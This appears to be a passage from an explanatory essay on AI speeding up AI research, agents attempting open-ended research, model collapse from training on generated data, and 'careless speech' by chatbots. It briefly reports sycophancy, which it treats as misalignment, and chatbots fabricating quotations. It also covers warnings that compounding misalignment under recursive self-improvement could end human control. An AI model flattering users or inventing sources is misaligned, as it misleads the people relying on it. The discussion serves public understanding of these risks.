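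These findings are good evidence that AI speeds up AI research. It is harder to tell whether that speed-up leads to further speed-ups. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling research labour. Bigger training runs account for part of progress, so software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if that matters as much as labour, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour. Cotra therefore estimates that doubling overall progress takes four to nine times the labour, and perhaps ten by now, because researchers have already used up the easier ideas.

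Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold boost, which fits surprisingly well. But when METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it questioned a similar staff survey because the sample was small and earlier METR research had found that people struggle to judge how much AI helps them.

Cotra's argument can be used to look for feedback. As ideas get harder to find, the boost from AI must keep growing just to maintain the new pace of progress. If Anthropic keeps up the doubled pace for several years without a surge in hiring or computing power, better models are probably supplying the extra labour. One year of data is too little to show this, especially since other causes were at work near the start. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

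In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. This too is mainly evidence of a speed-up, though one would also expect such a rapid rise early in a feedback loop. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and people supervised the work. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, who extended the trend to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. Thorstad's population example is a reason to distrust such extrapolation, especially if AI takes over the hardest work last.

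Anthropic's own position changed within three months. The company meets its policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" if it observes AI doubling the pace of progress or expects it to. In August the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster but did not believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that models from July had already crossed an early warning threshold.

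On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, in an amendment to its S-1, the filing US companies make before selling shares to the public. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The claim is therefore a forecast that AI will speed up research further, which is relevant to feedback but does not demonstrate it. Cotra thinks the observed doubling was already enough.

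### Research without a score to improve

Anthropic's benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with clear answers, but the growth model assumes that AI can do all AI research, much of which has no clear answers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an AI agent with six days, $3,000 of model credit, and further computing power for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

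The agents did all the engineering without human help. Their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, both clear rejections. The agents proposed ideas much like those of the human authors, but rejected them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing the design. Both agents finished with more than half of the credit unspent.

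Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers to the questions and knew that an AI had written the work. The main agent used Claude Opus 4.8, but Kirgis and colleagues found nearly all the same failures when they repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company. Both companies have since released stronger models.

The experiment tested whether researchers can hand whole projects over to AI, which is necessary for full automation but not for speeding up research. Its results fit METR's finding that AI cannot yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Both the results and METR's finding are evidence against a fully automated loop already running in mid-2026.

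AI systems may soon gain the judgement they lack. In an internal Anthropic test on choosing the next step at difficult points in real research sessions, Claude's score against human researchers rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

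DeepMind's paper relies on Erdil's estimates of r, but he remains fairly sceptical about runaway growth. In a November 2026 debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. This view is compatible with everything METR found, because feedback can weaken later even if the pace has doubled.

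### Whether safety research can keep up

Shah and colleagues worry about acceleration mainly because it would leave very little calendar time to respond to new risks. They propose using AI to accelerate safety work too. The plan depends on AI helping safety research about as much as it helps make models more capable, and the evidence gives some reason to doubt that it will. Developers can often measure capability with a benchmark score, which gives an agent a clear target. Much safety research involves deciding what evidence would settle a question, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were bad at this.

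Ord likewise expects recursive self-improvement to speed up the creation of risks more than the work of reducing them. Anthropic treats full recursive self-improvement as one of several scenarios. The Decoder quotes its warning that in that scenario, rare cases of misalignment could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood", until people lose control.

A steady speed-up would cause some of this trouble even if it didn't reinforce itself. If METR's central estimate is right, safety researchers at Anthropic have about half as much time as before to prepare for each advance.

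## Whether models degrade by training on their own outputs, and which harms come first

Guzdial doubts that AI can repeatedly improve AI. Wachter told TechCrunch that models could instead get worse with each generation as they train on text written by earlier models. Her published work, though, is mostly about how inaccurate AI text affects the people who read it.

Model degradation and public misinformation can each happen without the other, though they are connected because people and future models learn from the same web pages. A model that degrades in a laboratory misleads nobody. A model can also improve every year and still mislead its users, so evidence that models are not degrading does not show that the public is well informed.

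### How a copy of a copy loses detail

Suppose someone measures the heights of 100 people and fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to them by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make those heights most probable. They then discard the measurements, draw 100 new heights from the fitted curve, fit a second curve to those, and keep repeating these steps.

The fitted variance is on average slightly too small, because it measures the spread around the sample's own mean, which lies closer to the sample than the true mean does. With n samples, its expected value is (n − 1)/n times the true variance. With 100 samples, the expected variance therefore falls by 1% a generation, leaving about 37% after 100 generations (0.99^100). A few runs in which the variance happens to grow pull this average up, and in a typical run only about 13% is left.

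Even at 37% of the original variance, extreme heights have almost disappeared. A height at least three of the original standard deviations from the mean turns up about once in 370 draws from the original curve, but only about once in a million from the narrower one.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias in the variance estimate, but Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the variance still shrinks to zero. The errors multiply from one generation to the next, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance. The mean also drifts, because later generations don't use the original heights.

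The process is slow when there is a lot of data. Suresh and colleagues find that the number of generations before the spread vanishes grows roughly in line with the number of samples. They also calculate that, in a simple model of word frequencies, a word that occurs λ times in the original text has at least a 1 − e^(−λ/k) chance of surviving k generations. Rare words tend to disappear first. After 100 generations, a word that occurred 1,000 times has a better than 99.9% chance of survival, but a word that occurred 10 times is guaranteed only about a 10% chance.

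A language model can also make errors because it is too simple to represent its data or because its training produced a poor fit. *ForTIFAI* (2025) adds that generated text can over-represent common patterns even if the model has learned the data perfectly. Developers often set models to favor likely words, which makes the text more coherent but less varied.

### What the experiments found

The best-known experiment is in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues published in Nature in 2024. They took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia text. The model then generated a dataset of the same size, which they used to train the next generation, and they repeated the process. They measured perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next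 word. The first model had a perplexity of 34, roughly the uncertainty of choosing between 34 equally likely words.

Later generations of the model predicted real text less well. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled paragraph about church architecture, while the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Outputs generally became more typical of the first model, but a growing minority were things it would never have written. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance fell only slightly.

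That last result received less attention than the jackrabbit example, but it matters more for real models. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested it directly by training small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new set of stories the same size as the original. Error on test stories rose with each round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old.

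The mathematics is clearest for linear regression, where the researchers calculated the expected error exactly. If each round's data replace the previous round's, every round adds the same amount of error. If the data accumulate, the data from round i make up only 1/i of the total when added. Their noise has 1/i of the effect, so they add 1/i² as much squared error as the first round. Because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, the total added error never exceeds about 1.64 times the first round's.

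| Round | Error if data are replaced | Error if data accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

Errors in the table are relative to the first round's, which is set to 1. The test adds no new human data after that round, so in this respect it is harsher than reality. Even with accumulation, though, models that generated pictures of faces slowly got worse and stopped producing details such as glasses. The stories were also an odd stand-in for human writing, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written them.

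### Eight meanings of collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. Some researchers use it to mean that error grows without limit, some to mean any increase in error, and others to mean that rare data disappear. In one experiment on generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

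Until someone defines "degrade", both sides can cite the same result as support. Wachter's objection therefore has a problem similar to the one Khlaaf finds in AGI.

Schaeffer and colleagues think catastrophic collapse is unlikely because developers don't discard existing internet data after training a model. They predict that some rare data will be lost, though they can't say how much or how quickly, and warn that this may disproportionately harm minority groups. Two of them, including Schaeffer, also worked on the accumulation experiments, so their paper doesn't independently confirm those results. Their view is still consistent with the Nature experiment, in which keeping a tenth of the original data made a large difference.

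Others are more pessimistic. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, even a small share of synthetic data can trigger collapse, which persists in larger models and limits how far AI can improve itself. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Some of the work that finds harm from small amounts of synthetic data counts any extra error, compared with a model trained only on real data, as collapse. By that standard, a model can "collapse" and still be better than the one before it.

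More recent work studies networks in which models learn from each other, rather than single chains of models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows that collapse depends on whether a model receives data, directly or through other models, from an unstable source. A model trained entirely on synthetic data can avoid collapse if the model that supplies the data is anchored to stable sources. This is more reassuring for developers that control their data than for those that collect whatever is on the web.

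### Collapse in the models people use

No published study appears to have shown collapse in a deployed frontier model. Benchmark scores have kept rising, and METR estimated for Anthropic that they are rising faster than before. This is good evidence against a general decline but weaker evidence against a loss of rare knowledge, because an average can improve while performance on unusual cases gets worse.

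The collapse experiments also trained models on the unchecked output of earlier models, but developers can check some outputs before training on them, for example by running a program against tests or comparing a mathematics answer with a known solution. Discarding the failures adds information that did not come from the model. In the extreme case, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi from games against itself and became better than any human, because the rules of each game always determine the result.

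Checking that generated programs work doesn't necessarily make them more varied. Checking also requires a clear standard of success, which is missing for most questions about history, politics or how to live. Frontier developers publish little about their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the recent progress depends on checked synthetic data.

This affects the data forecast Shah and colleagues rely on, which is for a 2030 training run using 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4. The forecast depends on large stores of images, audio and video as well as growth in online text. According to The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026), the Pew Research Center found in August 2026 that over a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's launch showed signs of AI authorship. This report is second-hand, and those signs could include light editing. But if the figure is roughly right,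 much of the growth in online text does not come from human writing.

Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the large developers have already collected the older human text. They also cite an estimate that about a quadrillion tokens (words or pieces of words) are available for training, while Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion, or 1.5% of that. An archive protects well against collapse but helps less with a shortage of data, because it does not grow and contains nothing about events after its last entry. Wachter's point is therefore a reason to give less weight to DeepMind's data forecast, but it is far from enough to show that progress will stop.

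### Careless speech

Wachter makes a stronger argument in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), written with Mittelstadt and Russell. They develop the idea of careless speech, which is plausible output that misleads through errors, bad references or bias. They borrow from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who cares what the truth is and hides it, and a "bullshitter", who only wants to persuade and does not care whether the claim is true.

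Wachter and colleagues worry less about glaring errors than about subtle ones. Experts as well as beginners can fail to notice that a confident account of a scientific dispute is oversimplified. One such answer does little damage, but they think millions could gradually make public knowledge less accurate and more uniform, affecting science, education and democratic debate.

Wachter and colleagues trace the problem to how developers build language models. A model learns to predict likely text, so it tends to repeat whatever its sources say most often, whether or not it is true. Developers then adjust the model using people's ratings of its answers, and evidence suggests that raters prefer answers that sound assertive or agree with what they already believe. Wachter and colleagues call the resulting models "incidental truth tellers". They argue that more data will not solve this, because it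 can make a model more convincing without making it more reliable. They recommend careful selection of sources, feedback from experts and independent audits, and suggest that smaller models might sometimes be better.

*7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a 2025 BBC study in which more than half of leading chatbots' answers about the news contained significant errors. About a fifth of the answers introduced factual mistakes, and about one in eight quotations attributed to BBC articles had been altered or made up. Newer models may do better. *New sources of inaccuracy?* describes a case from February 2025 in which Google's AI search summaries presented as fact an April Fools' story about microscopic bees powering computers.

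These findings show that chatbots make errors. Showing that society's knowledge is getting worse would also require evidence about what people believe, how often they check the answers, and what they would have read instead. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the harm is hard to measure and that research on how far users believe AI answers is at an early stage. Like DeepMind, they predict a serious harm from early signs but cannot yet say how likely it is.

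*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) connects this harm to the earlier one by describing recent theoretical work in which model collapse leads to "knowledge collapse", a continuing narrowing of the ideas in circulation. If models stop producing rare facts and minority views, people who rely on them will encounter and write about those facts and views less often. The link is plausible, but the range of ideas among people could narrow even if every future model trained only on human text.

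### A legal duty to tell the truth

Wachter and colleagues found few existing duties to tell the truth in European Union law. Most apply to particular professions or public bodies, and they rarely cover private companies. Their most promising precedent was a German case in which the Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamatory suggestions in its search autocomplete. Autocomplete, like a language model, assembles text that no person wrote or approved.

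They propose a new duty on companies to minimise careless speech from general-purpose models and the commercial products built on them. Companies would have to align models with reliable sources and use a wider, more representative range of them. According to Oxford University (2024), the duty would include being open about training data and models' limitations, explaining how models are fine-tuned, and building in fact-checking and confidence scores. Wachter said that current incentives favour lower liability and higher profit over more truthful technology.

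A duty to be accurate is difficult to apply because someone must decide what is true. Wachter and colleagues want open, democratic processes to do this, and they accept that there is no complete, agreed set of truths to check a model against. But a majority can be wrong, and a government that dislikes an accurate answer could use the duty against the company that provides it. Requiring accuracy can also conflict with requiring a plurality of sources, because most sources are wrong on some questions.

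Their argument also gives too much weight to models' lack of concern for truth. People rightly rely on calculators, which have no concern for truth either. Whether people should rely on a model depends on how often it is wrong, on which subjects, and whether its users can tell. A duty to measure and disclose error rates, and to express uncertainty where those rates are high, would be easier to enforce than a general duty of truthfulness. It also would not require an official to decide each disputed question.

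### Present harms and severe ones

Careless speech is mostly a structural risk, though it does not fit neatly into any of the four risk areas in DeepMind's paper. Its harm comes from a very large number of outputs over years, whereas Shah and colleagues define a mistake as a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm. A single wrong answer is a mistake in this sense, and they give a similar example, in which an AI system takes a joke seriously and recommends glue to keep cheese on a pizza.

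Shah and colleagues rely on safety engineering to guard against mistakes, with measures such as keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, passing its actions through a separate safety check, and introducing it in stages. These measures are sensible for a power grid but do little for a chatbot whose individual answers are low-stakes. People also use chatbots for so many purposes that, according to Khlaaf, the usual methods have nothing definite to assess.

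Google DeepMind leaves out structural risks on the grounds that a developer cannot solve them alone. That reason is convincing for growing inequality or the balance of military power, but less convincing for careless speech, since a developer can do much of what Wachter proposes alone.

Some careless speech falls within the paper's scope anyway. Shah and colleagues count sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, as misalignment and attribute it to raters' preference for answers that match their own views. Wachter and colleagues blame the same preference. The paper's proposals for helping people find flaws in AI answers could therefore reduce careless speech as well as more dramatic deception. Shah and colleagues also hope that better alignment techniques will let governments hold models to loosely defined standards, which is close to what a truth duty would require.

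Critics who would put present harms first have a reasonable case. These harms already affect people, so researchers can study them and test remedies. Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer talking about a distant danger, because it makes their products sound powerful. Wachter and colleagues argue that talk of human-like intelligence and existential risk encourages people to trust what chatbots tell them. If so, warnings about AGI make careless speech more harmful as well as competing with it for attention. This is plausible, but the paper offers little direct evidence of how large the effect is. A warning that AI may be dangerous could just as well make people more cautious.

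In July 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), Wachter argued in Computer Weekly that the public is a shareholder in AI companies in all but name and should receive socially beneficial technology in return. In October, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) wrote in *Expert Comment* that, as companies warn of existential risks from their own technology, the public should demand more than promises of economic growth. They question why people should bear these risks, without denying that the risks exist.

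DeepMind answers that nobody can wait to see a severe harm before deciding how to prevent it, though Shah and colleagues add that other risks are also important. This justifies working on severe harms now, even with little evidence. Requiring every visible problem to be solved first would be a mistake, since some will always remain.

But the same reasoning leaves other harms to "observe and mitigate", which works only if someone can observe them. Shah and colleagues say structural risks develop slowly enough that, in principle, there is plenty of time to respond. Careless speech also does its damage slowly, but it is hard to notice because each error is small and sounds right. By the time the damage was obvious, people might have lost the reliable sources they would need to measure it.

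The practical response is to start now, by repeatedly testing chatbots on questions with known answers and tracking what their users come to believe. The BBC's study did a modest version of this testing, but the broadcaster had to check for itself how other companies' products handled its reporting.
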